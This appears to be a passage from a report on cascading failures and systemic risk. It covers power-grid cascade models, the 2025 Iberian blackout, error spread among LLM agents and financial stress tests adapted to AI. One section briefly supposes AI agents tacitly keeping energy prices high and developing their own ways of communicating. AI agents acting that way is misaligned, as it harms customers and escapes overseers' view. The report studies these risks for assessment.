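A typical cascade looks almost the same whether each failure causes an average of 0.9 or 0.99 further failures, since about half of cascades end after one or two failures in either case. But the expected total number of failures is ten times as large at 0.99, because a few cascades are very long. An assessor who had seen only a dozen short cascades would have little idea which value was correct.

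The expected total rises slowly at first and then steeply as λ increases, so small stressors that each raise λ can have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose λ is 0.8, which gives an expected total of 5, and three stressors each raise λ by 0.03. One stressor alone would raise the total to 5.9. Adding the three separate increases would give a total of 7.6, but together the stressors raise it to 9.1.

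Some of the best data on λ come from power grids. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) studied 14 years of records from a large North American utility. They treated power-line outages less than an hour apart as one cascade. Within a cascade, any gap of more than a minute started a new generation. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the initial outages. The average λ was 0.28, so each initial outage led to about 1.4 outages in total, counting itself. Cascading still made large events more common, since only 0.2% of cascades began with more than five outages but 2.7% ended with more than five.

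λ was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in cascades with it. Some of this difference may not come from cascading, because it is hard to distinguish a cascade from a common cause by timing alone. A storm can bring down several lines independently within an hour, and the method counts the later ones as consequences of the first.

According to *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), researchers need much less data to estimate λ than to observe the distribution of total outages directly. But λ is only an average, and the model leaves out how one failure causes another, which network models try to include.

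### Parts that fail when their neighbours do

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, proposed a model for both social behaviour, such as fads, and failures in infrastructure. Applied to failures, it works as follows:

1. Each part of a system has random links to some other parts, its neighbours.
2. Each part has a threshold, which is the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too.
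3. One part, chosen at random, fails.
4. Any part whose threshold has been reached also fails, and this step repeats until no more parts fail. Failed parts do not recover.

Suppose every part has a threshold of 18%, so it fails once that share of its neighbours has failed. A part with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one is 20% of five, but a part with six survives the first failure, because one is 17% of six. Watts calls a part "vulnerable" if a single failed neighbour can bring it down. He finds that one failure can spread through a large network only if the vulnerable parts form a connected cluster that extends through it.

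Adding links gives a failure more paths to spread, but it also makes each part less dependent on any one neighbour. A network with very few links is split into fragments, so a failure cannot travel far. When parts have many links, most can withstand the loss of one neighbour. If each part fails once 18% of its neighbours have failed, large cascades occur when parts have between about one and six neighbours on average.

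Near the upper end of this range, a system can look very safe. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials, each starting with a single random failure, 999 cascades stayed small and one took down nearly the whole network. In this model, the size of a cascade depends on where the first failure happens and how the vulnerable parts are linked, not on how large that failure is.

### Load that shifts to other parts

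When a line in a power grid disconnects, its power immediately flows through the remaining lines, and any line this overloads may disconnect too. Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published a general model of this process in 2002, in which each part of a network can carry a fixed percentage more than its normal load. Removing a random part usually had little effect, but if a few parts carried much more than the rest, removing one of them could start a large cascade.

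Suppose four identical lines share a load equally and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If the total load is 300 MW, each line carries 75 MW. When one fails, the other three carry 100 MW each and keep working. If the total load is 4% higher, at 312 MW, the same failure leaves each of the other three with 104 MW, and they all disconnect.

To estimate the risk of a cascade, an assessor needs to know how much spare capacity a system's other parts have when one fails. A stressor that uses up a little of that capacity may cause no failures by itself but still determine whether the next ordinary fault spreads.

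Grid operators try to prevent such cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires that a grid can lose any one component without overloading the others. The rule gives less protection when several components fail at once. Dobson and colleagues found that 8.4% of cascades began with two outages. If outages were independent, at most 0.2% would have. Most of these pairs were lines that met at the same substation, where a single fault can disconnect both.

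### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each part of network A depends on one part of network B, and the reverse. The cascade has four steps:

1. A random fraction of the parts in A fail.
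2. The parts of B that depend on them fail.
3. In each network, any part that has lost its connection to the main cluster also fails, because it is now isolated.
4. The partners of those parts fail, which isolates more parts, and the process continues back and forth until no more fail.

A network whose parts have four random links on average keeps a large connected cluster until it loses 75% of its parts. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after losing about 39%. In general, the fraction of parts that must survive to prevent collapse is 1/k for one network and 2.4554/k for two, where k is the average number of links per part.

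The interdependent pair also collapses much more suddenly than a single network, whose main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as the network approaches its threshold. In the pair, an initial loss of 38% leaves about 37% of each network working, but a loss of 39% leaves practically nothing. An assessor who had seen the effects of losing 10%, 20% and 30% could not safely extrapolate to 40%.

A network with a few highly connected hubs tends to withstand random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected part of the other. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, pairs of networks with hubs were more fragile than pairs with evenly spread links.

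The model probably overestimates the danger for many real systems. In the model, every part fails as soon as its partner does, whereas a hospital has emergency generators and a court can accept paper filings for a day.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, a cascade cut off power to mainland Spain and Portugal. A 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years and the first caused by voltage rising too high. The panel did not identify AI as a cause, but the case is useful here because investigators reconstructed a real cascade almost second by second.

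Grid operators keep voltage within limits partly by having power stations and other equipment absorb reactive power, a component of alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. If this equipment absorbs less reactive power, voltage rises. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high for them, but a disconnected generator stops absorbing reactive power, so voltage rises further for the others.

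Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid. Operators calm the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which raises voltage. |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lose another 208 MW. Voltage climbs. |
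| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
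| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses. |

Janusz Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, puts the total loss at more than 30,000 MW and the number of people affected at 55 million (Bialek 2026, in *Iberian blackout*). The Granada transformer had supplied only about 1% of that power. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was at 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected, still within the normal European limit of 420 kV.

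PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts at least 15 contributing factors in the final report. None would have caused the collapse alone. The main ones were:

- **Renewable plants:** many kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less whenever output fell, even if voltage was rising.
- **Conventional power stations:** several often provided less voltage control than the rules called for, and faced no financial penalty.
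- **Manual equipment:** operators had to switch shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of this capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- **Narrow margins:** Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kV, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that same level.
- **Protective settings:** some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted.
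- **Rooftop solar panels:** many switched themselves off as voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

Several of these were sensible precautions for those who took them. Disconnecting a generator early protects its equipment, and reducing the power swings dealt with a real danger. The precautions became harmful when they interacted, as the automatic selling rules did in the simulated stock market.

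The emergency plans worked as designed but did not help, because they were meant to disconnect customers when there is too little generation, not to control voltage that rises too fast. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse. However, UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, would not have kept the system in step with Europe. A safeguard therefore has to match the way failures spread, so an assessor can't simply add up every measure that seems to improve resilience.

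The panel's recommendations are all voluntary. It recommends that renewable plants respond to voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep its main network between 380 and 420 kV. It also recommends that operators check generators' protective settings and update emergency plans to detect fast voltage changes. The recommendation most relevant to small failures is to investigate every unexpected generator disconnection in normal operation, because a harmless disconnection may reveal a faulty setting that would matter in a crisis.

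### How well the models fit the blackout

If the three big disconnections count as successive generations, λ was above 1 for a few seconds, because each disconnection was larger than the one before. A long-run average such as the 0.28 from North America could not have predicted this, because λ depends on the state of the grid at the time. The branching model is better for estimating how many outages to expect over several years than for predicting an outage on a particular afternoon.

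The load-shifting model fits this blackout poorly. Bialek contrasts the event with more usual blackouts, in which lines disconnect one after another. Spanish lines were carrying less power than before, which helped push voltage up. An analyst checking only for overloaded lines would have taken the light loads as a sign of safety.

Watts's threshold rule is closer to what happened, since each generator disconnected when voltage reached its own limit. In that model, large cascades are possible in more networks when thresholds vary more, because the parts with low thresholds fail first and can bring down others. The Spanish generators with incorrect settings may have done the same. But they responded to grid voltage, which depends on more than how many of their neighbours have failed.

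Dependence between networks affected the recovery more than the collapse. Voice communications failed at some power stations and local distribution companies, which slowed the restart. Portugal's grid was fully working again by 12:22 a.m. the next day, and Spain's transmission grid by about 4 a.m. An assessor who had chosen only one of these models beforehand would have missed part of the event.

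### Errors that spread between AI agents

Companies now build systems in which several AI agents work on one task and use each other's output. Experiments have found that a later agent sometimes repeats an earlier one's mistake and sometimes corrects it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, placed a single false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. They described the results with a model similar to a branching process. In each round, β is the chance that the claim passes along one link between agents, and δ is the chance that an agent that has accepted it drops it. A claim held by few agents will spread at first if

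β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are linked. If every agent receives messages from three others, for example, ρ is 3.

In the fitted model, the claim eventually reached 82% to 100% of agents, depending on how they were linked, and it reached all of them when one central agent communicated with the rest. Agents rarely abandoned the claim, with the estimated rate of doing so, δ, never above 2.5% per round. In the decentralised groups, the rate at which the claim spread between linked agents, β, was 37%. Even if each agent had heard from only one other, δ would have had to be about 15 times as high to stop the initial spread. Software that traced claims between agents and intervened when necessary kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

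Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the accuracy of final answers instead. They tested three language models and six ways of organising the agents on questions that required combining facts from several documents. In some runs they put an error into one agent's input, and in others into the input that all the agents shared.

| Where the error entered | Average fall in accuracy |
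|---|---|
| One agent's input | About 2 to 4 percentage points |
| The input shared by all agents | 16 to 27 percentage points |

In these tests, an error shared by all the agents did several times as much damage as one that spread from a single agent. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when all its agents received one. The damage also depended on how the agents were organised. One model's accuracy fell from 34% to 28% when agents revised their work after feedback, but from 38% to 8% when they communicated in a mesh.

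The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted an agent as affected if it repeated or relied on the false claim, while Yu and colleagues checked whether the group got the answer right. A false claim can spread widely without changing the group's answer to a particular question.

The earlier paper *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) also found that organisation matters. Faulty agents reduced performance by about 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains. The explanation is that an agent at the top of a hierarchy can compare several answers before choosing one. This matters more than the exact figures, because the models tested are now old.

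*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. This could mean that later agents correct earlier errors, but it could also reflect differences between the models. The averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, which indicates that GPT-5.3 always went first and a Llama model always went third. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims whatever the earlier agents wrote. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

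Cascades among agents may be easier to study than those in power grids, because researchers can run the same system many times. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors and combined the results to predict how strongly errors would affect the final output. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. In another test, they disabled some of the agents' functions, which reduced accuracy from 32% to 17%. Repairing the one agent that their method identified raised it to 31%.

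Such measurements require access to every message between the agents. A company may have that access for its own system, but nobody has it for agents that belong to different companies and interact in a market. The experiments also used small groups of agents answering test questions, so they cannot show how often errors spread between AI systems in ordinary use.

### Harm without a failure

Interacting agents can also cause harm when none of them has made a mistake. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, built a taxonomy of risks that come from the interaction itself and that nobody could deduce by studying one agent. They developed two scenarios, one about AI agents in an electricity grid and the other about social welfare, which contain five patterns:

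- trading agents follow one another and make the energy market volatile;
- agents keep energy prices high without any explicit agreement;
- different kinds of agents interact and make the market chaotic;
- agents develop their own ways of communicating;
- agents in effect give people a social score, although nobody set up a scoring system.

Agents that keep prices high might each be doing what their owners want. Customers would then overpay every month while the count of failures stayed at zero, so none of the cascade models would detect the harm.

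Darius and colleagues describe the work as exploratory. Their scenarios help identify possible risks and suggest what to monitor, but provide no estimate of how likely any of the patterns is.

### Incomplete maps and uncertain thresholds

Network models require a map of what depends on what, and even the maps of well-studied systems have gaps. Spanish operators could not see most rooftop solar panels, and the investigating panel could not establish why some small plants stopped before the blackout. The trade publication Digital Substation also reports that the grid had too few high-resolution sensors for investigators to fully reconstruct the power swings that preceded it. AI dependencies are probably harder to map, because a company may not know which model its supplier uses, and the supplier can change it overnight. A missing link could bias the estimate in either direction, because in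 Watts's model an extra link can carry a failure to a new part or make that part less sensitive to each of its neighbours.

Small errors in thresholds can also reverse a result. In a large random network whose parts have five neighbours on average, Watts's condition implies that a single failure can start a cascade through much of the network if every threshold is 19%, but not if every threshold is 21%. This is because one failed neighbour is enough to make a part with exactly five neighbours fail at 19% but not at 21%. Nobody knows how much disruption a court or hospital can absorb from its suppliers to anything like this precision, so an assessor should try a range of thresholds and report whether the conclusion changes.

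Most small failures stop early, as 84% of the cascades in the North American records did, so this uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that every small failure could bring down the system. Dobson and colleagues included these short cascades because leaving them out would make longer cascades look more typical than they are.

AI incident databases tend to leave out short cascades, because journalists seldom report a fault that went no further. Suppose 100 faults occur independently, 90 cause nothing else, and each of the other ten leads to three more failures. Other failures led to 30 of the 130 total, so λ is 30/130, or 0.23, and the expected total per initial fault is 1.3. If a database records only the ten cascades that spread, λ appears to be 30/40, or 0.75, and the expected total appears to be 4. An organisation could avoid this error in its own records by logging every AI failure, including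 those with no consequences, and noting which earlier failure, if any, led to it.

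## Stress tests and measures of systemic risk

Financial regulators have more practice than almost anyone at estimating whether a whole system will fail. They know in detail what banks own and owe. The crisis of 2007–2009 severely tested their methods, many of which had treated each bank in isolation.

### Why regulators stopped judging banks one at a time

Before the crisis, regulators mainly checked whether each bank had enough equity, which is the value of its assets minus its debts. Equity absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum for the ratio of equity to assets, called the capital ratio, and usually weighted the assets by risk.

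A bank can meet the minimum and still fail through contagion, in which trouble at one firm spreads to others. A failed bank may not repay the banks that lent to it. A bank that needs cash may sell assets quickly, which lowers their price for every other owner. Lenders who see one bank fail may also withdraw their money from similar ones.

A small loss can start a run on many funds. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held about $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of the fund's assets. The fund could no longer pay investors a full dollar per share. Investors then rushed to withdraw money from other funds too, until the US Treasury offered a guarantee. Regulators have since added "macroprudential" policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, to their supervision of individual firms.

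### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) was the standard measure of trading risk before the crisis. An analyst chooses a period and a confidence level, such as a year and 95%, and estimates how likely losses of different sizes are, usually from past prices. If L is the loss over the period, the 95% VaR is the smallest amount x for which

P(L ≤ x) ≥ 95%

Losses therefore exceed VaR at most 5% of the time, but VaR gives no information about how large those losses are.

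Two loans can each be within a VaR limit that the pair exceeds. Suppose a bank limits the 95% VaR of any position to $10 million. It considers two loans, each with a 4% chance of defaulting and costing it $100 million. Each loan has a 96% chance of no loss, so its VaR is zero, which is within the limit. If the loans are independent, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the VaR of the pair is $100 million, ten times the limit.

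Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. In symbols, for a confidence level α, it is the average of VaR over every level above α:

ES = 1 / (1 − α) × ∫ VaRᵤ du, with u running from α to 1

For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 4% in which the bank loses $100 million and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss across that 5% is $80 million.

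| | One loan | Two independent loans | Two loans that always default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% | 4% |
| 95% VaR | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $80 million | $103 million | $160 million |

VaR is zero for the most dangerous pair, which has a 4% chance of losing $200 million. Expected shortfall ranks the pairs correctly. It is also subadditive, meaning that the expected shortfall of a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate figures. An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence between harms can therefore add the separate figures to get an upper limit. The limit does not hold for harms that do more damage together than separately.

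The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its rules for trading risk. Expected shortfall still depends on the same data, so both measures come out low after calm years. In August 2007 David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's finance chief, said the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price moves followed a bell curve, not even one such day would be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so the model behind his figure was wrong.

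In *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017), Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen and colleagues tested how well risk measures explained which large US financial firms lost the most market value between July 2007 and the end of 2008. A firm's own expected shortfall or volatility in the previous year explained almost none of the differences between firms. Its average loss on the market's worst days explained more, especially when combined with how much the firm had borrowed.

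### CoVaR and SRISK

Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* (2016) measures how bad things could get for the financial system when one firm is in distress. The inputs are the share prices of financial firms and some market-wide conditions, such as volatility and interest rates. The 99% CoVaR for firm i is the amount that satisfies

P(system's loss ≤ CoVaR, given that firm i's loss equals its own VaR) = 99%

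ΔCoVaR is the financial sector's CoVaR when a firm is in distress minus its CoVaR when the firm is having a typical week. For example, suppose the sector's weekly losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3% and have a correlation of 0.5 with one bank's losses. The sector's CoVaR is about 9.5% when the bank is in distress and 6% when the bank is having a typical week, so ΔCoVaR is 3.5 percentage points.

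Adrian and Brunnermeier point out that if a large firm split into many identical copies, each copy would have the same ΔCoVaR as the original. A ΔCoVaR threshold would therefore catch small firms that act as a herd, whereas a size threshold would miss them. But ΔCoVaR measures association, so a bank can score highly either because it causes trouble for others or because the same recession hits them all.

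Adrian and Brunnermeier calculated that a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the variation in ΔCoVaR during the crisis. This result is useful, but it is about predicting ΔCoVaR, not the money firms lost.

SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle described in a 2017 paper of the same name, estimates how much equity a firm would lack after a severe market fall. The formula is

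SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its equity, and k is the share of assets that it should hold as equity, often 8%. LRMES is the fraction of W the firm would be expected to lose if the market fell sharply, for example by 40% in six months. If a bank with $950 billion of debt and $100 billion of equity would be expected to lose half its market value, it would be left with $50 billion of equity and $1,000 billion of assets. It would need $80 billion of equity, which is 8% of its assets, so its SRISK is $30 billion.

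Brownlees and Engle found that by early 2005 SRISK already ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to systemic risk, and all five later failed or needed help. But identifying the most exposed firms is easier than predicting when a crisis will start. Stefano Giglio, Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt tested 19 measures of systemic risk in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy* (2016) and found that few predicted economic downturns well on their own, though an index that combined them did better.

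### How a stress test works

Measures that rely on past prices are a poor guide to shocks that have not happened yet. A stress test instead applies a specified shock to a model of the system, or to its real participants. Suppose ten identical banks each have $100 billion of assets, including $40 billion of the same type of bond, and $6 billion of equity. Each must keep equity of at least 5% of assets, and every $10 billion of bond sales lowers the price by 0.5%. A complete test has four steps:

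1. **Choose a shock.** The bonds lose 3% of their value.
2. **Work out the effect on each firm.** Each bank loses $1.2 billion, and its ratio falls from 6% to just under 4.9%.
3. **Work out how firms react.** Each bank sells $2.8 billion of bonds and repays debt, which would bring its ratio back to 5%.
4. **Work out the effects on others.** The ten banks together sell $28 billion, so the price falls by another 1.4%. Each bank loses about $500 million on the bonds it still owns, and its ratio drops to 4.5%.

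The banks end up with lower ratios than before they sold anything. If only one bank had sold, the price would have fallen by 0.14%, costing that bank about $50 million, so testing it alone would have revealed almost no problem. The automatic selling rules in Kohli's simulated market had the same effect.

Tests of individual firms usually concentrate on the first two steps, but they can still be very useful. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors learned the size of each bank's shortfall, and the government promised to supply any equity a bank could not raise, which helped restore confidence.

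### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

To study the later steps, the Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses how they would respond to ten business days of market turmoil after a geopolitical crisis. It describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world. In the scenario, yields on UK government bonds rose by 1.15 percentage points and the extra yield on corporate bonds by 1.3 points, so the prices of both fell sharply. A medium-sized hedge fund also defaulted.

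The exercise had two rounds. In the first, the firms described what they would do, and the Bank added up their answers, scaled them to the whole market and compared what firms expected of one another. In the second, the Bank worsened conditions in the corporate bond and lending markets to reflect those answers, and asked the firms to reconsider their responses.

Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a position loses value. They met most of these calls by pledging bonds they already held, and many then hurried to rebuild their reserves. Pension schemes had to put £16.5 billion into the funds that protect them against changes in interest rates. They raised much of this by withdrawing from other funds, which forced corporate bond funds to sell about £7 billion of assets, perhaps half of them in sterling markets.

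Insurers and other investors were also withdrawing money, and banks would buy and hold only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds, with five banks accounting for 85% of that. There was what the Bank of England calls a "jump to illiquidity" in the market, in which sellers so outnumber buyers that prices must fall quickly before trading can continue.

The exercise also found that firms' plans could not all work. Many firms expected to borrow more cash against their bonds. Banks were willing to renew almost all existing loans of this kind, but would increase lending to fewer than 20% of the clients in the exercise. They had the money but worried about which borrowers might fail next. Each bank's caution was reasonable, but together the banks removed a source of cash that their clients were counting on.

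The government bond market held up, but not by a wide margin. Sales reached 70% of the amount that banks were willing to absorb before demanding better terms. If the markets that banks use to hedge these bonds had deteriorated severely, sales would have reached 130% of that amount.

These results depend on the date and the shock. The Bank used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash against government bonds than they borrowed, but during 2024 they became large borrowers. The sample leaned towards big firms, and two weeks is too short for loans to go bad. The results also rely on firms knowing what they would do in a panic. The results are therefore better evidence of how firms' plans conflict than of how much money a real crisis would cost.

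### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for combinations of shocks that could cause it. Suppose one of the ten banks also has $50 billion of loans, and fails once it loses all $6 billion of its equity. It would fail after a 15% loss on its bonds, a 12% loss on its loans, or a 7.5% loss on the bonds together with a 6% loss on the loans.

The combined routes can be much more likely than the separate ones. Suppose annual gains and losses follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5% for the bonds and 4% for the loans. Each single route then requires a three-standard-deviation loss, which has a chance of about 0.13%. An analyst who examined each shock separately and added the probabilities would get 0.27%. But if the two are independent, the chance that they together cost the bank at least $6 billion is about 1.7%, roughly six times as high.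 With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 4.2%.

Reverse stress tests suit the problem of small harms better than ordinary stress tests do, because the analyst does not have to decide in advance which shock is severe enough to study. Supervisors have begun to use them on a large scale. In December 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced a test for 2026 in which 110 banks would each look for geopolitical events that could reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points.

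However, a reverse stress test can only find causes of loss that are already in its model. The people running it can also dismiss an unwelcome combination of those causes as too far-fetched to plan for.

### When stress tests gave false comfort

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together owned or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, and their US regulator used a stress test to set their capital requirements. The test showed little sign of trouble before the government took control of both companies in September 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator had never updated the estimates in the test's model as mortgage lending changed, and had assumed a much milder fall in house prices than the one that occurred.

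The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European stress test of July 2011 with a main capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, against a required 5%. By October, lenders had lost confidence in it and governments had to break it up. The test examined whether Dexia's assets would cover its debts, but the bank also relied heavily on short-term borrowing that it could not replace.

Acharya, Engle and Diane Pierret compared official tests with SRISK-style estimates in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (2014). They found that the tests projected losses reasonably well but required too little capital, because the rules gave some assets, such as government bonds, very low risk weights. A test can therefore model a shock accurately but still use a poor measure of resilience.

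Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve had not yet included it in a stress test. Including it in the 2022 test would probably not have helped, because that year's severe scenario was a recession like the last one, with very low interest rates.

### What financial authorities have tested on AI

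In June 2026, members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities around the world, were particularly concerned that "a combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities" (FSB, 2026). The vulnerabilities included high asset prices, government debt, private lending and outages at critical firms. The FSB treated advanced AI as a new complication because it could sharply increase the risk of cyberattacks, and because firms might cause further problems if they rushed to fix security flaws.

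Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August. According to the FSB, he warned that investors' growing use of borrowed money was interacting with high share prices, a concentrated market and optimism about AI in ways that could make a fall in prices worse. The FSB says he also warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence across the system. He gave reasons for these warnings but did not estimate probabilities.

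The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes two ways AI ties firms together. Lenders and investors are financing AI companies through increasingly complex and circular deals, so losses in one area are more likely to spread to another. Financial firms also use the same AI technologies and providers. The Bank concludes that these links, together with higher interest rates and government debt, have raised the risk that several vulnerabilities cause trouble at once.

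The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, comes closest to describing an accumulation of small harms. Its report *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) points out that financial stability has relied on cyberattacks rarely succeeding or overlapping. Cheap automated attacks could undermine both conditions. If many firms suffer separate disruptions, the cumulative effect could impair the whole system even if no single attack would.

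The ESRB also describes how such attacks could exhaust response capacity. Security teams rank software flaws by severity and fix the worst first. AI can find so many serious flaws that teams may leave the lesser ones open for long periods, and attackers can chain several lesser flaws into a serious attack. This is another case of the screening problem, except that here attackers look for the flaws that defenders set aside. AI can also shorten the time from when a flaw is discovered to when attackers widely exploit it from weeks to hours. Firms must then choose between installing a fix quickly, which may cause an outage, and testing it first, which leaves them exposed.

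In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, models from late 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, and the newest models in the ESRB's July report could complete them all. This is good evidence that capability is rising, but not of how often attacks on banks will succeed. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. It assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios, the mildest of which involves scattered attacks on smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms.

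In the US Federal Reserve's spring 2026 survey, 50% of market participants named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 30% six months earlier. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reports that the survey covered only about 20 people, so the rise represents roughly four more people mentioning AI. The survey records what some professionals worry about but, unlike a stress test, doesn't show which firms might fail.

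British authorities have the most detailed test plans. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario involving advanced AI. Another exercise, scheduled for December 2026, will cover how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents. In October, an industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider.

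The Bank is also studying AI agents that trade. It warns that agents reacting to the same information could speed up withdrawals and sales even when each works as its owner intends, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). With the Bank for International Settlements, it is running Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets. The danger is probably limited for now, since only 2% of financial firms responding to an October survey used agents with broad autonomy, though 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions.

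AI has a smaller part in the Bank's second system-wide exercise, which covers private markets and is due to finish in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a global recession. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that officials have discussed making AI the subject of the next exercise but have not decided.

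These exercises divide AI into a cyber problem, a trading problem and a problem of overvalued shares. This keeps each test manageable, but the FSB is concerned about combinations. A fall in AI shares could leave banks with less equity in the same week that an attack stops some of them from making payments and trading agents all try to sell. A bank might survive each of these separately but not all three together. To find out, the Bank would have to put them into one scenario or run a reverse test that could find the combination.

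### Exercises outside finance

Exercises on AI in other fields have mostly tested decisions rather than measured losses. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to rehearse their response to an AI security incident. It held a second exercise that September and used what it learned in a guide to sharing information. Such exercises can reveal that participants do not know whom to call, but they do not show how many incidents the participants could handle at once.

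Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition in AI, covers a longer period. Players act as governments and companies, and facilitators decide what follows from their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws lessons from 43 games. The games can reveal reactions that a modeller might not expect. They are weak evidence of how likely an outcome is, because the outcome depends partly on the facilitators' beliefs.

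### Testing a society instead of a bank

A stress test of a court system would need substitutes for the quantities that bank regulators take for granted.

| In a bank stress test | Possible substitute for a court system |
|---|---|
| Assets and debts | Staff hours available, and the work already waiting |
| Equity | Hours that staff could spare in an emergency |
| Minimum capital ratio | The longest delay after which a decision is still useful |
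| Loans between banks | Reliance on police, lawyers, software suppliers and other courts |
| Forced sales | Postponements and referrals that give other offices more work |
| Emergency loans from a central bank | Visiting judges, overtime and extra funding |

British financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. A bank might decide, for example, that customers can go no more than a day without making payments. A court, hospital or benefits office could set a similar limit without expressing every harm in money.

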